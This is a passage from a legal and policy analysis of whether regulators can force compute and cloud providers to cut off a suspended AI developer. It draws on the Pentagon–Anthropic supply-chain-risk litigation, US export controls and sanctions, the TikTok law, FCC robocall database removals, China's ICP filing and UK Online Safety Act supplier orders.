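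The big suppliers kept doing business with Anthropic. On March 4 Anthropic received a formal letter that was much narrower than Hegseth's post, and within days Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said publicly that Claude would stay available for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The Northern District of California's account of the damage mentions customers who left and others who were frightened, but no loss of computing power. Trade associations supported Anthropic in court, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon and Google. By June, AWS was selling Anthropic's newest model.

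According to Premise 4, a supplier will obey more readily than a developer. Here the suppliers had valuable Pentagon contracts to protect, yet they waited for the formal document and then read it narrowly. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lawful order, because their lawyers had good grounds to think this order was void.

### What the procurement statutes allow

The Pentagon eventually relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a company from supplying technology for sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

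The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713), which lets federal agency heads exclude risky suppliers from their technology purchases. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and omits the word "adversary". Challenges under the act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

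Both statutes apply to subcontractors. The Pentagon can tell a contractor to keep Claude out of the systems it builds for the military. But the contract clauses that impose this restriction apply only to the covered defense work, as Mayer Brown (2026) advised in March, and a contractor may keep its other business with Anthropic.

The direction of supply matters even more for compute, because these laws control what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. When Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is the buyer and the Pentagon receives nothing. Even the broadest reading of "supply chain risk" covers protecting the Pentagon's supply chain, not cutting off Anthropic's by ordering Amazon to withhold chips.

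### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change AI vendors by ordinary lawful means. The court moved at emergency speed and took 17 days. If a regulator needed a contested injunction against Marram and got it just as fast, more than a third of a 45-day suspension would already have passed.

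The government had already begun to abandon the wider ban. Its lawyers backed away from Hegseth's statement during argument in the California case, though they still refused to agree to an injunction against it. The statement had no legal effect by April, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Lawfare reported that at a hearing in July, Lin asked about the "secondary boycott", her term for the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and a government lawyer replied that it was no longer in the case.

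Lin ruled on the merits on August 27. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity and argued that the court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth himself had issued the order with immediate effect, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that disobeyed. That threat gave the post practical force even though it had no legal basis.

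She also held that the § 3252 designation was unlawful. She read the statute as covering hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon had asserted that no milder measure would work but gave no sign that it had considered one. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

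Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve protected speech. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

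In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict. The court also ordered the parties to explain, among other things, whether the government had yet taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic.

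On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual limits on Claude. The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account, explains that the majority read the word to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. A vendor that might build its own limits into a product could therefore be a supply chain risk, even if it was open about its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered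 unreasonable.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's and Hegseth's posts; the § 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
| Source of the risk in the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the statute require hostile or covert conduct? | Yes | No |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |
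| Ban on all commercial activity | Unlawful | Not under review |

Both outcomes can stand because the courts reviewed different actions under differently worded laws, and the Pentagon can have power under one statute but not the other. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the Washington majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) takes its title from this distinction.

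On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the Washington panel ruled. Neither proceeding is likely to revive the ban on commercial activity, since the government has conceded that the ban had no statutory basis.

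### What remains of the ban

After the September ruling, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. But Amazon and Google can rent Anthropic as many chips as they like.

Some contractors may go further than the law requires. On September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the "Defense Industrial Base", meaning the companies that supply the military. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) notes that the commerce secretary had said a day earlier that he trusted the company. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360 after the D.C. Circuit's decision, suggested that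 contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. A small contractor may find that simpler than proving it never used Claude in its military work, but a cloud company with billions of dollars in business from Anthropic has good reason to do the extra paperwork.

### The government's case and the need for a statute

The government had a serious argument for refusing to depend on Claude. A military that builds an AI model into its operations needs to know the model will work when needed, and nobody can fully inspect a model's inner workings. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by the contract. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real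 time for permission to depart from its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for a military customer. Thayer's organization, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position, and he filed a brief for the government in Washington.

Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then shifted its concern to possible hidden faults in future versions. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally opaque. Even if the Pentagon's fears were entirely justified, they would be a reason to stop buying Claude, not to stop Amazon from renting Anthropic the chips it uses to serve a bank or a hospital.

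A license suspension would be easier to defend in court than Hegseth's post, because the regulator would be acting under a licensing law, after a finding about a particular model, and the developer would have a right to a hearing. The California ruling therefore does not show that courts would strike down every order to a supplier. The court based its finding of retaliation on what officials had said about Anthropic and its finding of a due process violation on the lack of notice, and a regulator can avoid both mistakes.

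A government cannot easily make up for the missing authority with general law, which offers only a contract right that the provider may choose not to use and court orders that depend on a judge's view of the provider's role. A provider that cuts off a customer in response to an invalid order may also be sued for breach of contract. A statute could resolve these problems by specifying when compute providers must stop supplying a suspended developer and by protecting those that comply from lawsuits. Without such a statute, premise 4 holds only where the provider is willing or a court has already intervened. The June directive to Anthropic, by contrast, invoked export control law, which already forbids some companies from supplying certain customers.

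## Export controls and sanctions as existing duties to refuse compute

Some suppliers already have to refuse compute to certain customers. Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States may need a US license before it rents large numbers of American AI chips to a Chinese company. Denial orders and financial sanctions, which are older, are closer to a license suspension because they stop suppliers from dealing with a company the government has named. But Congress created these powers to deal with exports and foreign threats, whereas Marram is an American company with a safety fault.

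### How the remote-access rule works

The November rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

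BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company even if it was outside China. The guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went further in November by restricting rentals of computing power. Under a new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing power to a customer headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. The same rule applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered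 in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

Suppose an operator in Norway wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and has already agreed to rent 400 of them to a Chinese company, which is enough to count as significant. If the seller knows about the agreement, it needs a license to ship the chips. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a company deliberately avoiding the facts, so the seller can't protect itself by not asking who the operator's customers are. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

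Suppose the operator had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but makes the agreement a year later. The new use requires a license even though the chips stay in the same building, and this time the operator has to get it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a change of use can trigger the requirement even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of US content does not apply.

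The operator might put 200 of the chips in Norway and 200 in Sweden. The rule adds the two sites together if they are "linked data centers", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the sites run separately, each has its own total, and neither would reach the threshold.

An operator that was already serving a covered customer before November 19 has 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions", so its incentive to cut off the customer is the risk of losing its own supply of chips. BIS's 90-day transition for existing customers would make little sense in a license suspension, because the provisional order in the July FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days, halfway through the transition.

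The rule applies to both training and inference, so the operator generally does not have to find out which one the customer is doing. However, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. To use that exemption, the operator has to know what its customer is running, and it normally cannot see this on rented machines.

### Converting the threshold into chips

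A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capability that US export controls use. The formula for one chip is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-add operations per second × bit length

A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, and the regulations use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Chip makers usually count a multiply-add as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of 2.

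Nvidia's published peak speed for the B200 is about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the chip's TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Dividing 12 million by 36,000 gives 333.3, so a customer passes the threshold with its 334th chip. The Norwegian operator's 400 chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million. The table shows the same calculation for an older Nvidia chip and for Rubin, which Nvidia introduced in January 2026.

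| Chip | Peak speed (trillions of operations per second) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so one rack is below the threshold and two are above it. As chips get faster, customers will reach the same threshold with fewer of them.

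This threshold is low for frontier AI. If Marram's chips reach their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000, and all 40,000 together have 640 million, or 53 times the threshold. A customer exactly at the threshold, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in the July FRONTIER Act. The threshold would therefore cover any developer training a frontier model, but also many customers without enough compute to train one.

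Earlier US policy was more generous in one respect. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a January 2025 rule that would have let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to an individual buyer under a license exception for small volumes. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The older limit would have applied to the chips a buyer received in a year, while the newer one applies to the computing power a data center provides to covered customers.

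### Controlling the chips or the customer

The remote-access rule is close to a ban on serving certain customers, but legally it controls chips. A company needs the license to export them, send them from one foreign country to another, or change their use within a foreign country. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely reverse it.

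A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, and the regulations use "in-country" transfer to mean a transfer within a foreign country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not become law, would control access more directly. According to FDD Action's summary (2026), it would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access, including through cloud services. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Williams reports in *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud*. If it became law, BIS could require a license for the access itself, without having to find that chips were transferred. But the bill covers access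 by a "foreign person", so it would not let BIS stop an American operator from renting American chips to Marram.

A provider-side order would instead have to forbid the operator from supplying Marram, regardless of who made the chips or which country they were in. The regulator could name Marram directly and would need a numerical threshold only if it wanted to leave Marram enough compute for its lawful work.

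### The industry's reaction and objections

Suppliers reacted to the November rule within days or weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and SuperMicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the firm's estimate that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule.

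Much of this reaction concerns another part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters can avoid that requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips with more than two months of the 90 days left. This is better evidence about cloud services, and it supports premise 4 because the operators seem to have taken the threat seriously before BIS punished anyone. They also had an unusually strong reason to obey, because a data center that loses access to Nvidia's chips may have no future business.

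Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as key issues for industry to raise. An operator with several sites may need to separate the compute it sells to Chinese customers from the rest, which could mean reorganizing a network designed to share work efficiently. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". When operators signed those customers, they could rely on BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014.

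A week before the rule, SemiAnalysis published *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), which supported some restrictions on China but warned that poorly designed ones would damage US interests. It also argued that politicians were not considering the effects of legislation on remote access.

The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used the 2018 act to impose the restrictions without first giving notice or taking comments.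 That made the rule quick to introduce, but BIS had to choose details such as the threshold before hearing from the companies that would apply them.

### Denial orders

BIS can take away a company's export privileges by issuing a denial order, usually after the company has violated export law. Others may no longer export controlled goods, software or technology to the company, or service controlled items it has already obtained from the United States. The order applies even to suppliers that did nothing wrong, and BIS publishes the company's name so that they can check for it.

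BIS can also issue a temporary denial order without hearing from the company first, if it finds this necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. This is the closest thing in export law to an emergency license suspension, because BIS can act before proving a violation in a full proceeding and suppliers must obey at once.

The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE shows how much damage such an order can do. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran, and Commerce agreed to suspend a seven-year denial order as long as ZTE complied with their agreement. On April 15, 2018, Commerce activated the order after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE relied on American suppliers for essential components, including Qualcomm's phone chips. On May 9, it announced that its main business operations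 had ceased.

ZTE recovered because President Trump intervened on its behalf and Commerce lifted the order in July, after the company paid a $1 billion penalty, placed another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its leadership. The case is good evidence that suppliers will obey an order against a large customer, and that a cut-off can force the customer to settle. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a cut-off would affect an AI developer. ZTE needed a steady supply of parts, whereas a developer that rents its chips could lose all of them in an hour, and one that owns them could keep working without new deliveries.

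BIS could issue a denial order only for an actual or threatened export violation, not for a safety fault alone. Even then, the order would apply only to items that had left the United States or were going to leave. If Marram rented chips in Norway, an order might make it very difficult for the Norwegian operator to keep supplying it. An operator in Ohio could keep renting chips to Marram, because renting out a machine in Ohio to an American company is not an export.

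### Financial sanctions

Sanctions come closer to a direct ban on serving a customer. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. A US person, which includes any company organized under US law, generally may not provide goods or services to a listed party. Cloud computing is a service, so the ban applies regardless of where the chips are or whether they are American. It also covers any company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, even if OFAC has not named that company.

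A listing takes effect immediately unless OFAC issues a license that gives suppliers time to end their contracts. OFAC can fine a supplier even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed party. This standard is stricter than the "knowledge" test in the remote-access rule and gives cloud companies a reason to check all their customers against the list.

Even large companies fail to catch every sanctioned customer. In 2023 Microsoft paid about $3.3 million to settle claims by OFAC and BIS over software and services that had reached sanctioned people and places, including Russian-occupied Crimea. Microsoft often sold through other companies and lacked complete information about its final customers. An operator enforcing Marram's suspension would have the same problem if it rented some of its chips to a reseller.

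Microsoft's dealings with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, show how quickly a cloud company can act. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns nearly half of it. Four days later, Nayara's employees lost access to Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on July 28, arguing that Microsoft was relying on its own interpretation of European sanctions and that neither US nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored access by July 30.

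The risk of breaking sanctions law was enough to make Microsoft stop serving Nayara, a paying customer in India, without an order that named Microsoft. But Microsoft may have done more than the law required, and it reversed its decision within about two days of the lawsuit. The case also involved office software, which a cloud company can suspend without affecting other customers. Marram would be a much more valuable customer, and its operator would probably examine the law more carefully before shutting down a 40,000-chip cluster.

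### Voluntary reports under the Cloud Security Act

All of these duties depend on providers knowing who their customers are, and some also depend on providers reporting what they find to the government. Two House members introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on June 30, 2026, to make such reports legally safer. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

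Under current law, chiefly the Stored Communications Act of 1986, cloud companies generally may not give customers' data or records to the government without legal process. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) and the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) both say this creates legal risk for companies that want to report suspicious behavior. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee and is sponsoring the bill with Gottheimer, also said it would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the sponsors' own descriptions of the bill mention only voluntary reporting.

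Industry would accept a voluntary system more easily than a duty to refuse service, but a voluntary system would do little for a regulator suspending Marram's license. The bill would not protect an operator that volunteered Marram's records, because Marram is not associated with a foreign adversary. The operator could also keep supplying Marram. Legal protection for disclosure is still a useful idea, because it could let an operator answer a regulator's questions about Marram's accounts without worrying about a privacy lawsuit.

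### What would transfer to a domestic suspension

Congress could use several parts of these systems in an AI licensing law. A regulator could publish the names of suspended developers and their affiliates, as OFAC and BIS do with the companies they target. An ownership rule like OFAC's 50 percent rule would cover unlisted subsidiaries. If an operator unwittingly rented chips to Marram through a reseller, a "knowledge" standard would treat it more fairly than OFAC's strict liability. That standard would still punish an operator that deliberately avoided finding out.

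The remote-access rule addresses later changes of use, and that feature would also be valuable here. An operator might have no suspended customers when it buys its chips, then receive a request from Marram a week after another provider cuts Marram off. A continuing duty would cover that request, while a one-time order to Marram's existing suppliers might not.

The legal basis for refusing service would not transfer so easily. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which requires an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A flaw that Marram's own engineers introduced in California would be hard to describe that way. The Treasury has put American organizations on its sanctions list before, but because of their alleged foreign connections.

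Even then, the Constitution limits how the Treasury can treat American organizations. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the listing of an Oregon charity over its ties to terrorism. But it also held that the Treasury should have told the charity its reasons in time and obtained a warrant before freezing its assets. Stopping an operator from supplying Marram does not necessarily freeze Marram's property, so the warrant ruling might not apply. The notice requirement probably would, unless the emergency was too urgent to allow time for notice.

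Export law also lets officials move faster than most domestic regulators can. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the general federal requirements for public comment on new rules and from much of the usual court review of agency decisions. Congress accepted those exemptions in a law about foreign policy and national security. An AI regulator would have similar freedom only if Congress granted it, and courts would probably look more closely at an order against an American company whose software millions of Americans use.

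The attempted ban on TikTok is a closer precedent for a law ordering hosting companies to refuse a particular customer. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use emergency powers to stop American companies from providing internet hosting and other services to the video app, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because the 1977 act does not let the president regulate the exchange of "informational materials". Marram could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers.

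Congress passed a separate law in 2024 that prohibited companies from hosting or distributing TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok. The ruling shows that a statute can succeed where an emergency order failed. But the Court relied on the government's concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data and stressed that its decision was narrow, so a law suspending Marram for safety reasons would need its own justification.

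Under the law, hosting companies and app stores faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could have totaled hundreds of billions of dollars. TikTok went offline on the evening of January 18, 2025, just before the ban took effect. The law did not change, but TikTok returned the next day after Trump promised that companies helping it would not face penalties, and it publicly thanked him for reassuring its service providers. Apple and Google did not restore the app to their stores until February 13, after the government gave them further assurances.

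## How other licensing regimes cut off barred firms through their suppliers

Regulators in some ordinary industries use suppliers to shut out firms that lose a registration or break a rule. By contrast, Congress wrote the TikTok law for a single company, and export controls deal mostly with foreign threats. US phone carriers must refuse calls from companies that the regulator has removed from a database, and American payment firms must block unlawful bets. Chinese hosting companies may not serve an unregistered website, and British courts can order suppliers to withdraw from an online service. Like an order to Marram's cloud operator, these duties fall on suppliers that have done nothing wrong. They provide some evidence about how quickly a cutoff works, what mistakes occur and how firms evade it.

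### Phone carriers and the robocall database

Robocalls use an automatic dialer or a recorded or artificial voice, and many are illegal. They often pass through several phone companies before reaching the person who answers. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, opened the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that handles voice calls must now file its business details and a description of how it keeps illegal calls off its network. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings. To enforce the filing requirement, the FCC lets a carrier accept calls directly from another company only if that company's filing is in the database.

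When the FCC removes a company's filing from the Robocall Mitigation Database, all other carriers have two business days to stop accepting the company's calls, so the FCC does not need to find out which carriers the company uses. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) describes a removed company as effectively disconnected from the US phone network.

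The FCC used this power on a large scale in August 2025. On August 6 it removed 185 companies because they had not submitted plans and certifications due in February 2024 (tlp.law, *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD*, 2025). On August 25 it removed another 1,203 (Mondaq, *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*) and gave carriers until August 27 to stop accepting their calls. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* estimates that the two orders removed about 13.7 percent of all filings. On September 30 the FCC removed thirteen more companies and again gave carriers two days to stop accepting their calls (tlp.law, *FCC Removes Ananya Traders LLC and Other Companies from RMD*, 2025).

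The two days cover only the carriers' part of the process. In March 2024, almost 17 months before the August 25 order, the FCC had told the companies named in it that their filings were deficient. In December 2024 it published a list of more than 2,400 deficient companies. The August orders removed about 1,000 fewer companies than were on that list, which suggests that many corrected or withdrew their filings when they faced disconnection. A delay this long was acceptable for missing paperwork, but it would not be acceptable if an AI regulator had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

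A carrier that keeps accepting a removed company's calls risks a fine of up to $23,727 per call, a cap the FCC set in 2023. Carriers pay their own compliance costs. The rule has no immunity clause, but a carrier sued by a removed company could argue that federal law prohibited it from accepting the calls. As an exception, carriers must still connect 911 calls from a removed company's customers.

Removing companies in bulk can lead to mistakes. The Mondaq article says the FCC apparently removed some of the 1,203 companies in error. A removed company needs the FCC's consent to file again, which the article calls "a long and laborious process". During that time, a lawful business could lose all its customers because no other carrier may connect its calls.

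It is hard to tell how many illegal calls the removals prevented, because the August orders penalized companies for missing paperwork, and some of those companies may have been carrying very few calls. The FCC (2026) announced the removal of 14 more companies in September 2026, after they failed to correct their filings or respond properly to an order.

The FCC also suspects that some people create "dummy filings", entries with no real phone company behind them, so that a removed company can quickly start calling again under another name. Filing costs only $100, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Fines Robocall Filers Up to $10K for Database Shenanigans*. In July 2026 the FCC proposed holding back suspicious filings before they appear in the database, such as those that share an address or owner with a removed company. It also asked whether companies should have to provide a letter of credit,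 a bank's promise to pay on their behalf. A removed company would then need to persuade a bank to back it again each time it changed its name.

### Hosting companies and China's website filings

China requires websites hosted on the mainland to register with the government, a process usually called ICP filing (for "internet content provider"). Under State Council rules from 2000, a commercial site needs a license and a noncommercial site needs a filing. Rules from 2005 prohibit hosting and internet access companies from serving a noncommercial site that has not filed. The host usually checks the customer's identity and submits the paperwork. The provincial communications authority then has 20 working days to process a complete filing.

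The host can enforce the rule before a site goes online. In the Chinese data centers that offer AWS services, for example, a customer's standard web connections stay closed until the customer has a filing or license. Until then, the customer can rent a machine and install software on it, but the public can't visit the site in the usual way. The host only needs to check whether the domain name has a valid registration, so it doesn't have to inspect the site's content.

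The 2005 rules also cover sites that lose their permission. If the authority closes a site, even temporarily, the host must immediately suspend or end its service. This closely parallels ordering providers to cut off a suspended AI developer. The basic fine for a host is 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400), which is trivial for a large cloud company, but the host also needs its own telecoms license, so it has much more to lose than the fine. The host pays for the checks itself. If a customer sues over a cut-off, the host's main defense is that the law required it.

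The system can remove very large numbers of websites. In December 2009 the government began a campaign against pornography and unregistered sites, and some hosts disconnected many customers to avoid trouble. The number of websites in China fell by 41 percent in 2010, from about 3.2 million to 1.9 million, according to official figures. The authorities had also made it harder to register Chinese domain names, so the filing rule was not the only cause.

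A site can avoid the filing requirement by using a host outside mainland China, often in Hong Kong, though Chinese internet filters may slow or block it. Some people also buy domain names that already have a filing, or register a harmless site and change its content later. The host's initial check therefore doesn't guarantee that the registered owner still controls the site or uses it for the declared purpose.

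### British court orders against suppliers

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires many websites to protect users from illegal and harmful material, though they don't need a license to operate. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a service that breaks the rules up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a fine is not enough, Ofcom can ask a court to impose "business disruption measures" on the service's suppliers.

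A service restriction order requires suppliers such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines to stop supporting the service. An access restriction order requires internet access companies or app stores to make the service harder for people in Britain to reach. Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm, or would probably fail. The court can issue an interim version of either order before Ofcom has established a breach.

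The act does not list cloud hosting among its examples of suppliers, but its definition includes any service that helps provide the regulated service "directly or indirectly". *Access denied*, an analysis of the bill by the campaign group Open Rights Group, took this to include companies such as AWS and Cloudflare. But a host might struggle to obey such an order, because the court must limit the order's effects to users in Britain as far as possible. Although a host can often block British visitors, it can't switch off a shared machine for only one country.

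To get an order, Ofcom must name each supplier, give evidence that the supplier supports the service and propose what the supplier should do. The court then considers whether the order is proportionate to the risk of harm, taking into account the rights of the supplier and the service's users. It also sets a compliance deadline and an expiry date. Ofcom's *Online safety enforcement guidance* says Ofcom will normally talk to suppliers before applying, which could help it avoid asking for something they cannot do.

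An order can require a supplier to end a contract, even one it signed before the law took effect. The order should protect the supplier if its customer sues for breach of contract, although the act has no separate immunity clause. A supplier that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. The sections on these orders do not specify who pays the supplier's costs. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court made trademark owners reimburse internet companies for the cost of blocking counterfeit sellers, but a court might treat a public regulator differently.

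Ofcom does not appear to have obtained any of these orders so far. It came closest in a case against a US-based suicide forum reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications prioritised investigation into provider of online suicide discussion forum* dates the start of the investigation to April 9, 2025. On May 13, 2026, after fining the forum's provider £950,000, Ofcom announced it was preparing to go to court, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026).

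The forum was already blocking many British visitors, but registered users could still log in without hiding their location until the forum closed that gap. On July 20, Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that it no longer had legal grounds for an order, because it has to show that a service is still breaking the rules. The unpaid fine was not enough, and the law did not allow a conditional order that would take effect if the forum removed its block. After 15 months, people in Britain could still reach the forum by disguising their location with a virtual private network (VPN).

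The threat of an order may still have helped. The forum blocked most British users, and major search engines removed links to it after the investigation. Howse (2026) reports that seven other services hosting harmful material blocked British users after Ofcom began checking whether they complied. Fines seem less likely to explain this behavior. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, counts 31 fines against 11 providers, totaling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000.

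Griffiths asked for changes to the law that would let Ofcom apply for orders against services that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. He also asked for a lower threshold for interim orders, and for orders that can cover copies of a banned site without another court hearing. He warned that even these changes would not make the court process very fast. For urgent cases, he suggested a new power to order the service itself to act on an interim basis, much like an order directed at an AI developer.

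Ofcom has also discussed using these powers against the social network X. In January 2026 it was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of the image editing features in its Grok AI chatbot. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that officials were willing to seek a court order but said the investigation would first have to meet a high standard. X has many more lawful users than a suicide forum, and a court would have to consider their interests.

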